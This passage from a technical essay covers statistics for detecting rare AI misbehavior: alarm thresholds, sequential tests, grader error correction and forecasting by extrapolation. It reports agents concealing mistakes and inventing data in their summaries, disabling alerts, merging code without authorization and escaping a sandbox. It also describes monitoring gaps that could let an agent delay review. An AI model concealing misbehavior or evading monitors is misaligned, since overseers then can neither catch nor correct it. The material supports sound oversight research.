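| Alarm unless the rate is shown to be under the limit | upper bound, 4.4 | alarm |

The last two wordings differ in who bears the burden of proof. If the alarm depends on the lower bound, whoever wants it raised has to show that the model exceeds the limit, and the developer benefits from testing little. One occurrence in 50 episodes is an observed rate of 20 in 1,000, but its lower bound is about 0.5 in 1,000, so the alarm would not go off even though the observed rate is 20 times the limit. If the alarm depends on the upper bound, the developer has to show that the model is below the limit, which under the rule of three takes at least 2,995 samples.

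Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right for serious acts, since the developer controls the model, the budget and the size of the test. But if the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a model's true rate is 0.9 in 1,000, the developer would need roughly 250,000 samples for an even chance of proving that the model is within the limit. In practice, developers will have to get the rate well below the limit, and whoever sets the limit should take that into account.

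The criterion also has to state the confidence level and whether it applies to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end after a clean test is $3.7/n$, compared with $3/n$ under the rule of three. A developer with 3,300 clean samples would be under a limit of 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three but over it by the interval.

A further fix is to allow a third result. The alarm sounds if the whole interval is above the limit, the model passes if the whole interval is below it, and anything else is undecided. More samples narrow the interval, although slowly. Suppose the observed rate stays at 1.5 in 1,000 as the test grows:

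| Occurrences | Samples | 95% interval, per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.3 to 4.4 | undecided |
| 15 | 10,000 | 0.8 to 2.5 | undecided |
| 30 | 20,000 | 1.01 to 2.1 | alarm |

Settling the matter takes ten times as much testing, and even then the result is barely conclusive. "Undecided" therefore needs a consequence, or there will be little pressure to reach a result. The criterion could bar the model from unsupervised work until the result is in, and treat the model as having failed if there's no result within a month. The deadline also determines who bears the burden of proof when the money for testing runs out.

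### An alarm rule with two error rates

It's often simpler to write the rule as a count instead of using intervals: "Run 10,000 episodes, and sound the alarm if the behavior appears in five or more." It's then clear whether the rule has been met, and its properties can be calculated before the test begins. Such a rule can trigger the alarm for an acceptable model or fail to trigger it for an unacceptable one. Butler and Finelli give the traditional names for these errors, producer's risk and consumer's risk, after the party that suffers from each.

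To calculate them, the writers of the criterion have to name an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one. Suppose these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the acceptable rate, testers should expect one occurrence in 10,000 episodes, and the chance of five or more is 0.4%. At the unacceptable rate they should expect ten, and the chance of four or fewer is 2.9%. Rates in between give results in between:

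| True rate, per 10,000 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but makes the rule miss the unacceptable model more often. With an alarm at three or more, the rule would miss the unacceptable model 0.3% of the time and sound for the acceptable one 8% of the time. At eight or more, it would almost never sound for the acceptable model but would miss the unacceptable one 22% of the time.

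The alarm triggers at five occurrences in 10,000 samples, which is half the unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000. The trigger has to be that low to catch most models whose true rate is 1 in 1,000. The developer should have to accept this in writing before the test, because a developer whose model sets off the alarm with five occurrences will be tempted to argue that the observed rate is still under 1 in 1,000.

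Only a larger test reduces both errors. With 2,000 episodes, an alarm at the first occurrence would wrongly flag 18% of acceptable models and miss 14% of unacceptable ones. An alarm at the second would wrongly flag 2% and miss 41%. Butler and Finelli found the same pattern for tests that run until a set number of failures. When the unacceptable system fails ten times as often as the acceptable one and the producer's risk is 5%, a test that stops at the first failure accepts more than half of the unacceptable systems. Waiting for the second failure reduces that to about 10%, and waiting for the third to about 2%.

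The ratio between the two rates matters as much as their size. To keep both errors at or below 5%, separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,300 episodes, with an alarm at three occurrences. Separating 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 16,000 episodes, although both rates are higher. Testing whether a model misbehaves twice as often will therefore take more episodes than testing whether it misbehaves ten times as often.

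### OpenAI's limit for behaviors nobody has named

The rules so far assume that testers know what to count. A company releasing a model also worries about misbehavior that nobody has thought of, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI set a detection limit for it. Before looking at real traffic from GPT-5.4, they publicly predicted that the traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behavior at or above a certain rate, which they derived from four choices.

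The researchers took about 700,000 conversations from a two-week window that began a week after the release. They assumed that their audit, an automated search followed by a check of its results, would find any new type of behavior that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. Requiring more than one occurrence makes sense because a single odd reply among 700,000 is easier to overlook or dismiss as a glitch than ten similar ones. They allowed a 5% chance that a behavior above the limit would appear fewer than 10 times. Since they couldn't know how many new types there might be, they assumed at most 10.

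The last choice calls for a correction. If each of ten behaviors had a 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one did could be as high as 50%. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so giving each behavior a tenth of the allowance, 0.5%, keeps the total at or below 5%. The limit is then the rate $r$ at which

$$P(\text{fewer than 10 occurrences in } 700{,}000) = 0.005$$

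A behavior that should appear 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer. Twenty in 700,000 is 2.86 in 100,000, the figure that the researchers registered. The choices raise the limit step by step:

| What the test must achieve, in 700,000 samples | Expected occurrences needed | Limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence of one behavior, 5% error | 3.0 | 0.43 |
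| Ten occurrences of one behavior, 5% error | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| Ten occurrences of each of ten behaviors, 5% error in all | 20.0 | 2.86 |

Requiring ten occurrences raises the limit about fivefold, and allowing for ten types raises it by only another quarter. Allowing for 100 types would have raised the limit to about 3.4, so there was little reason to keep the number of types small.

The audit found no new type of behavior, as predicted. The procedure put the burden of proof on OpenAI, because the researchers could claim there were no new behaviors only if the audit found none. A bad result had no other consequence, so the procedure sets a detection limit, not an alarm criterion, though an alarm criterion could easily be built on it.

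The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more occurrences. The only evidence for it is that the audit retrospectively found calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as if it had run a search. That behavior occurred in 11 of every 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 and in 35 under GPT-5.4, which would be about 77 and 246 occurrences in 700,000 turns. An audit that finds something that common could still miss something that appears 10 times, and the researchers call the evidence limited. The 5% accounts only for chance in sampling. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to notice a pattern, the limit would be over 9 in 100,000.

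Even if we take the limit at face value, a new behavior that occurs in 2.8 of every 100,000 turns would have had a more than 5% chance of going unnoticed. If there were enough such behaviors, some would probably have been missed, and at 100 million turns a day each would occur 2,800 times a day.

### Samples that repeat each other

All of these calculations treat every sample as a fresh draw. Testers often economize by writing a limited set of prompts and running each one several times, and then the samples from one prompt tend to agree. If $m$ prompts are each sampled $k$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt, the test is worth about

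$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. At $\rho = 0$ the prompt makes no difference and every output counts in full. At $\rho = 1$ all outputs from a prompt agree and only the number of prompts counts. With 1,000 prompts, 10 samples each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 outputs are worth $10{,}000/5.5$, or about 1,800. If all are clean, the upper bound is about 1.6 in 1,000 and not the 0.3 in 1,000 that the rule of three gives for 10,000.

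The correlation is 0.5 when a few prompts elicit misbehavior 50% of the time and the rest never do, which gives a direct check on the formula. Ten samples from one of those few prompts will almost certainly include misbehavior, so a test that finds none rules out more than about 3 such prompts per 1,000. Each elicits misbehavior half the time, so the overall rate could still be 1.5 in 1,000, close to what the formula gives.

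The alarm rule makes far more errors when the risk is concentrated in this way. Suppose testers apply "five or more in 10,000" to 1,000 prompts sampled 10 times each. At the acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000, the test has an 18% chance of including a bad prompt, and one bad prompt is usually enough to produce five occurrences, so the false-alarm rate rises from 0.4% to about 12%. At the unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, the test may include only one bad prompt or none, so the share of bad models that the rule misses rises from 2.9% to about 24%.

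Running the same prompts more often hardly helps. At 100 samples per prompt, the 100,000 outputs would be equivalent to 1,980 independent ones, and more repeats could never raise that number above 2,000. Running 10,000 different prompts once each would give 10,000 independent outputs. Repeats are useful for a different purpose, measuring how likely a particular prompt is to elicit the behavior, as in Anthropic's blackmail test.

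A test in which the behavior never occurs can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because there are no occurrences to correlate. Unless earlier tests of the same behavior supply a value, the cautious choice is to set $\rho$ to 1 and count prompts rather than samples. The same caution applies when samples share something other than a prompt. Twenty scenarios that differ only in the characters' names should count as little more than one, and agents that can read each other's messages should count as one group.

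Time is another shared factor. Rates in ChatGPT traffic vary from week to week, so a sample from two weeks, however large, captures only two weeks of that variation. The limit of 2.86 in 100,000 is valid for the weeks Williams and colleagues sampled, because they defined it as a rate over those weeks. Applying it to the rest of the year requires assuming that those weeks were representative.

### Testing every week

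A monitoring team will apply its criterion again and again, and every application is another chance of a false alarm. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of sounding for an acceptable model, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

After two or three false alarms, people will stop responding. The rule of five in 10,000, with its 0.4% false-alarm rate, does much better, but it would still raise a false alarm in about 17% of years. A team that used it to track 20 behaviors, the number in the study of GPT-5.4, would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

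Repeated testing also helps a developer who wants a model to pass. The rule misses an unacceptable model 2.9% of the time. A developer who retests after each failure, making only small changes that don't affect the behavior, has about a 26% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. The criterion should therefore fix the number of attempts and require the developer to report every run, including abandoned ones.

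For a fixed schedule of tests, the simplest correction is a stricter trigger. Raising it from five in 10,000 episodes to six cuts the chance of a false alarm for one behavior to about 3% a year. A model that stays at the unacceptable rate then has a 7% chance of passing any one weekly test, but less than a 0.5% chance of passing two in a row. Catching it on the second test allows another week of misbehavior, so for acts where a week matters, the team would have to test more episodes instead.

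A fixed trigger doesn't help testers who check results as they come in and stop when they like the results, but sequential tests are designed for that. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the ratio starts at 1. Each occurrence multiplies it by 10, and each clean episode multiplies it by $0.999/0.9999$, which lowers it by about 0.09%.

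To keep both error rates at about 5%, the testers sound the alarm when the ratio reaches 19, pass the model when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise continue testing. The model passes after about 3,270 episodes with no occurrence or about 5,830 with one. The alarm sounds if the second occurrence comes within roughly the first 1,850 episodes, or the third within the first 4,400. An acceptable model passes after about 4,000 episodes on average, compared with 6,300 for a fixed test with the same error rates, and a bad model usually fails sooner. Testers may check the ratio after every episode because the boundaries already allow for repeated checks. Like the verdict "undecided", the rule needs a maximum length, since a model whose rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates can keep the ratio between the boundaries for a long time.

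A team monitoring a model already in use may never want to stop and declare it safe. It can then drop the lower boundary and sound the alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20. If the true rate is at or below 1 in 10,000, the ratio doesn't grow on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

A long clean record delays detection, though. After 100,000 clean episodes, the ratio is so small that a model that suddenly turned bad would need about 40 occurrences just to bring it back to 1. The usual remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below that, so that earlier good behavior can't offset later bad behavior. Resetting gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a monitor that keeps resetting will eventually raise a false alarm. The team has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm, say once in five years, and simulate the rule on an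 acceptable model to find the boundary that produces that rate.

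## How detection errors distort a measured rate

The calculations so far treat the count of occurrences as correct. But the count comes from a grader, usually another language model, which misses some real cases and flags some transcripts that don't contain the behavior. These mistakes shift the measured rate a little when the behavior is common, but when it is rare, false flags can make up most of the measured rate.

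### When false flags outnumber real cases

Suppose testers have a million transcripts, 10 of which show the behavior. A grader with 80% recall catches 8 of them. It also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 transcripts that don't show the behavior. Because nearly all of the million are in that group, even this low false-positive rate produces about 100 false flags. The grader reports about 108 cases, of which 8 are real, and the raw rate is nearly eleven times the true one.

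The distortion depends on how common the behavior is. With the same grader:

| Real cases per million | Real cases flagged | False flags | Raw rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 99 | 0.81 |

At 500 real cases per million, the errors cancel because the grader misses 100 real cases and falsely flags 100 others. When the true rate is higher, the raw rate is too low, but never by more than 20%. When the true rate is lower, the raw rate is too high, and the percentage error grows without limit as the true rate approaches zero.

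A limit of 50 flags per million would trigger an alarm even for a model that never misbehaves, because the grader would still flag 100 of every million transcripts. The raw rate also changes little when the true rate changes. If the model misbehaved twice as often, the flags would rise from 108 to 116, and chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10.

One remedy is to send the flagged transcripts to a more careful reviewer. If that reviewer throws out 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 12 flags remain and 7 of them are real, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. OpenAI built its current monitoring this way, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system, classifiers that need little compute check the model's internal activations and pass anything suspicious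 to a model that reads the conversation, and an investigating agent then reconstructs the case. False alarms still keep OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for most traffic, and it has switched paging off for its employees' use of the coding agent Codex.

### Correcting the rate

Testers who know the grader's error rates can work back from the flags to the true rate. Let $r$ be the true rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. The flag rate $f$ has two parts, the real cases that the grader catches and the innocent transcripts that it flags:

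$$f = R\,r + F\,(1 - r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f - F}{R - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. In the example, $(108 - 100)$ per million divided by $0.7999$ gives the true rate of 10 per million.

The trouble is that the numerator is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the grader still flags 108 transcripts per million and its true false-positive rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the testers have estimated that rate slightly wrong:

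| False-positive rate the testers assume, per 10,000 | Corrected rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35 |
| 0.90 | 22.5 |
| 0.95 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 4 |
| 1.10 | −2.5 |

A 10% error in the false-positive rate more than doubles the corrected rate or makes it negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical screening, notes that a negative prevalence estimate is meaningless. In general, a 1% error in $F$ changes the corrected rate by $F/(Rr)$ percent, which is 12.5% here. Errors in recall have a much smaller effect. Testers who believed recall was 70% when it was 80% would get 11.4 per million.

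Measuring the false-positive rate $F$ precisely takes many transcripts that someone has verified as clean. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and checked its judgments against 164 labeled pairs. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A grader with a 3.2% false-positive rate would flag 32,000 of every million innocent transcripts. If the false-positive rate were 1 in 10,000, a million verified-clean transcripts would yield about 100 false flags, give or take 20 by chance, so even that many would measure the rate only to within about 20%.

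The number of flags in the test also varies by chance. Even if the testers knew $F$ exactly, the corrected rate from one million transcripts would have a 95% interval from about −15 to 35 per million. A careful report has to include both kinds of uncertainty in its result. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of language models for authoritarian leanings, does so by repeatedly resampling the test material and the human-labeled examples together and recomputing the corrected figure each time.

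At these rates, reading the flagged transcripts is a better use of time and gives a much better estimate than subtracting the 100 expected false flags. Reviewers who read all 108 and discard the false ones are left with 8 confirmed cases. The estimate then no longer depends on the false-positive rate, and dividing by recall gives $8/0.8 = 10$ per million, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 if the recall figure is right.

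If human readers wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags, they add 5 cases to the 8 real ones, and the estimate rises to about 16 per million. A second reader who decides without seeing the first reader's verdict removes most of those errors.

### What a count of zero rules out

Reading the flags can't help with the cases that the grader missed. If the grader flagged nothing in $n$ transcripts, the rule of three limits the rate of *detected* cases to about $3/n$. The detected rate is the true rate times recall, so the limit on the true rate is

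$$r < \frac{3}{nR}$$

At 50% recall, the upper bound on the rate doubles. If recall is unknown, it could be arbitrarily close to zero, so a report of no detections is compatible with any rate.

A grader's recall can be far lower than its users expect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that graded agents handling customers' transactions and found that the grader's recall for patterns of defects was about 0.2. On one batch, it reported no defects. The correction formula doesn't help there, because with no flags and no false positives it returns zero whether recall is 100% or 1%. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a grader can't be used to bound the true rate without independent human data.

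They also estimated that if the grader flags a defect in one turn out of ten, the true share would be between 29% and 56%. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they measured recall over patterns of defects, while the flag rate counts single turns of conversation. Recall has to be measured in the same unit as the rate it corrects.

### OpenAI's count of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on the monitor, powered by GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the coding agents its employees use. Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of agent runs). It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, some of which came from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report, the common misbehaviors each appeared in under 1% of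 traffic, and the most serious appeared only in synthetic tests.

Taking "tens of millions" to be 30 million, the zero at the highest severity supports these bounds:

| Recall for the gravest behavior | Upper bound per million trajectories | Expected cases in the five months, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 15 |
| 1% | 10 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 |

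The last column is $3/R$, which doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, so only better knowledge of recall can reduce it. If the real total were 20 million or 60 million, the bound on the rate would change, but the number of grave cases that could have gone unnoticed in the logs would stay the same.

OpenAI's one piece of evidence about misses was that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with cases they hadn't. If there were 30 such reports (an invented figure), catching all of them would put recall above about 90%, but only for the kind of misbehavior employees notice. An agent that discreetly sabotaged something would be unlikely to appear in their reports. OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehavior and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

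Recall also depends on coverage, because a monitor can't catch misbehavior in transcripts it never reads. In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system to find weaknesses. According to Diario TI's summary of their findings, about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed, because the system skipped the points where an agent condenses its own history. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses.

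A monitor with 80% recall that reads 90% of the traffic has an overall recall of 72% if misbehavior is spread evenly, and less if misbehavior is more common in the unread traffic. The attack on Hugging Face began in hacking evaluations where OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors, so recall there was zero.

The moderate alerts are easier to interpret. False alerts can't outnumber all alerts, so the false-positive rate at this severity is at most 1,000 in 30 million, or 33 per million, a third of the rate in the earlier example. Staff can also read all 1,000 transcripts. If they confirmed half and recall was 80%, the true total would be about 625 cases, or 21 per million. With 20% recall, it would be 2,500 cases, or 83 per million. Uncertainty about recall therefore leaves a fourfold range even with 500 confirmed cases.

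### Behavior that the model conceals

A grader's recall can vary because the model it watches may hide what it is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had done this during training. When an agent's work outgrows the text it can hold at once, it writes a summary to continue from. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, an article from the Turkish state news channel TRT Haber, some of these summaries contained instructions for later stages to hide mistakes, invent missing data, or be open only if asked. A monitoring system detected the behavior on July 9, 40 days after the training run ended.

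The instructions appeared in 2.15% of Sol's summaries, more than 200 times the 0.01% ceiling for some behaviors described as "rare" in Anthropic's cards. A sample of 200 summaries would almost certainly have contained one. So the delay can't have come from a shortage of samples. More likely, no grader checked for such instructions, or nobody had run such a grader on the summaries.

For GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, the figure was 0.27%, an eighth of Sol's. Astra may do this less often, but the same drop would appear if it did it as often and worded its notes so that the grader caught one-eighth as many. The two percentages can't distinguish these explanations, and testing the second would require planted examples in Astra's style. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports OpenAI's caution that the disclosed cases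 are examples and don't measure how often misalignment occurs.

A measured rate can fall because a model conceals more of its misbehavior, even if it misbehaves just as often. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per million transcripts and conceals 10% of those cases, and the grader catches 90% of the open cases and 5% of the concealed ones. Overall recall is 81.5%, so the grader finds about 8 cases per million. If the next model misbehaves just as often but conceals 80% of its cases, recall falls to 22% and the grader finds about 2. The measured rate drops by almost three-quarters although the true rate hasn't changed. If the developer planted only open test cases to measure recall, it would still get 90% and have no reason to doubt the drop.

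Much of today's monitoring depends on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, and says the company evaluates how easily its models can be monitored, both in training and before deployment. OpenAI adds on its alignment blog that such monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative and legible. If training rewards a model less when its reasoning reveals misbehavior, the model may learn to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it. OpenAI's policy is therefore to leave the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample.

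The protection is incomplete. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which served as its monitor in March. Diario TI reports that OpenAI believes advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. This doesn't prove that models use that control to hide things, but it weakens the case for applying an old recall figure to a new model. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI similarly warns that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

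### What the criterion has to fix about the grader

Measuring a rate starts with a written definition of the behavior, because a grader's errors can only be judged against one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions and defined monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Its graders found severe cases in around 2% of sessions, including agents that merged code into the main version without authorization. That is about 600 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts, if OpenAI's total was 30 million. The two teams had different users, agents and severity scales, so the gap doesn't show that either count is wrong.

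The definition also has to settle ambiguous cases. OpenAI disclosed that one agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. This case would meet a criterion about agents that "disable monitoring" unless the criterion requires intent. A criterion based only on the act is easier to verify. If the criterion does require intent, it should specify what evidence is enough. It should not require an admission in the model's reasoning, because a model that conceals its intentions would then never be counted.

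The grader should stay the same for as long as people compare its results. This includes its model version, its instructions, the score at which it flags a transcript, and which parts of the transcript it reads, including whether it sees the reasoning. When OpenAI tested monitors built on different models, those based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more misbehavior than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, though OpenAI attributes part of the advantage to instructions tuned for Sol. A team that switched from one of these models to another halfway through the year would see its measured rate change even if the agents behaved the same.

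A grader's recall can differ between models even when the grader itself is unchanged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers can reuse a grader's measured error rates on another model only by assuming that the grader makes the same errors on both. That is the assumption most likely to fail when the new model is better at concealment, so testers should measure recall again for each new model.

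Testers can measure a grader's recall by mixing transcripts that contain the behavior into the ordinary stream without telling the people who run the grader. If the grader catches 80 of 100, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 71% to 87%. To be 95% confident in the bound after a clean test, testers can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the count and 2.5% for the recall. The bound is then $3.7/(0.71\,n)$, or about $5.2/n$ instead of $3/n$. The planted transcripts should include concealed cases as well as obvious ones, and the criterion should report recall separately for each kind. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That is encouraging, but OpenAI reconstructed the attack itself after studying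 it, and an attack nobody has seen may be harder to catch.

Auditing a random share of the unflagged transcripts can reveal missed cases without anyone having to imagine what they look like. OpenAI sends the next reviewer 5% of the traffic that its first classifiers don't flag. Such an audit needs a lot of traffic. With 10 real cases per million transcripts and 80% recall, it would find an average of one missed case per 10 million transcripts of total traffic. At 100 million transcripts it would find about 10, which implies 200 missed cases against 800 caught and recovers the recall of 80%. This recall estimate is too high if the next reviewer overlooks the same cases as the classifiers.

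Only flags that human reviewers confirm should count, and the criterion should apply its limit to the confirmed rate divided by recall. Otherwise a developer could benefit from using a grader that misses more cases. Suppose the limit is 20 per million and reviewers confirm 10 per million. With 80% recall the corrected rate is 12.5 per million and the model passes, but with 40% recall it is 25 and the alarm goes off. If a clean result counts as a pass only when recall meets a set minimum, developers also have no incentive to leave recall unmeasured.

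Teams still have to replace graders eventually, because an old one will fall behind the models it monitors and its provider may withdraw it. The criterion can allow a change between rounds of testing and forbid one after a bad result. Before switching, the team should run both graders on the same stored transcripts and have people confirm the flags from each. If the old grader yields 40 confirmed cases at a measured recall of 40% and the new one yields 80 at 80%, the corrected total is 100 for both, and the old record remains comparable. If the corrected totals differ by more than chance allows, at least one recall figure is wrong, and the team should find out which before relying on either grader.

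## Forecasting rare behavior by extrapolation and targeted sampling

Counting occurrences doesn't help when a behavior is too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Some researchers instead measure how close each input comes to producing the behavior, then extend the trend to larger numbers of inputs. Others make the behavior common by altering the model or searching for inputs that trigger it, then calculate how common it would have been otherwise.

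### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate the trend. Two queries may draw refusals every time a tester tries them, even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. The count of harmful answers is zero for both, but Jones and colleagues' five-step method uses the difference in probability.

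1. Take $m$ test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each. Sampling is slow when $p$ is tiny, so in most of their experiments they chose one harmful sentence and computed the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
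3. Keep the ten highest scores. The $i$-th highest of $m$ scores marks the level that a share $S$ of about $i/m$ of all queries exceeds.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
5. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$, solve for $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$. The result is a forecast of the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among the $n$.

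The double logarithm is easier to follow if we write the probability as $p = 10^{-k}$. A straight line then means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent $k$ by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 ($k = 4$), and the tenth riskiest, which stands for the riskiest in a typical hundred, has 1 in a million ($k = 6$). The exponent falls by a third with each tenfold increase, so the line continues like this:

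| Number of queries | $k$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Testers who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that a million queries would include at least one that produces the behavior about once in every 15 tries.

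### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is roughly a counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values.

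One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, under which the chance of exceeding a level $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = e^{-(\psi - \mu)/\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the location and spread. At high levels $\epsilon$ is tiny, so $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$ is almost equal to $\epsilon$. Taking logarithms gives $\log S \approx -\psi/\beta + \mu/\beta$, a straight line in $\psi$.

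The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. A language model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of a probability, falls as a power law during training. Trying more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability might fall as a power law too. The analogy is suggestive but isn't proof. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that some distributions in the Gumbel family, including the normal distribution, have tails that bend. The bend matters less as the test set grows, but may still matter with a few hundred or a thousand queries. The main evidence for the line is therefore how well it has predicted.

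### How well the line predicted

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries, and they removed those that already contained the key term of the answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the smaller set instead of only the top ten.

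The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets. It covers the worst query, behavior frequency (the share of queries above a cut-off) and aggregate risk (the chance of at least one occurrence).

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, average error | 1.7 (50-fold) | 2.4 (250-fold) |
| Worst query, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
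| Behavior frequency, average error | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk, average error | 1.3 (20-fold) | 2.5 (300-fold) |

The line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describes the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Such misses matter less than they seem to, because the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny, and it makes no practical difference whether it is $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-16}$. Measured in plain probability, the average error was under 0.02. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

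A model can word harmful help in many ways, so one exact sentence is a poor proxy for it. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled each query at least 100 times and counted every answer that contained the key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but the forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

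They also tried the method on misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered two-option questions under each prompt about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any system prompt was off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, about 15%, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. It was too low 24% of the time, while the log-normal was too low about 90% of the time. When no test prompt had pushed the model above 50%, which is when a developer would want a forecast, the errors were larger, at 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the log-normal.

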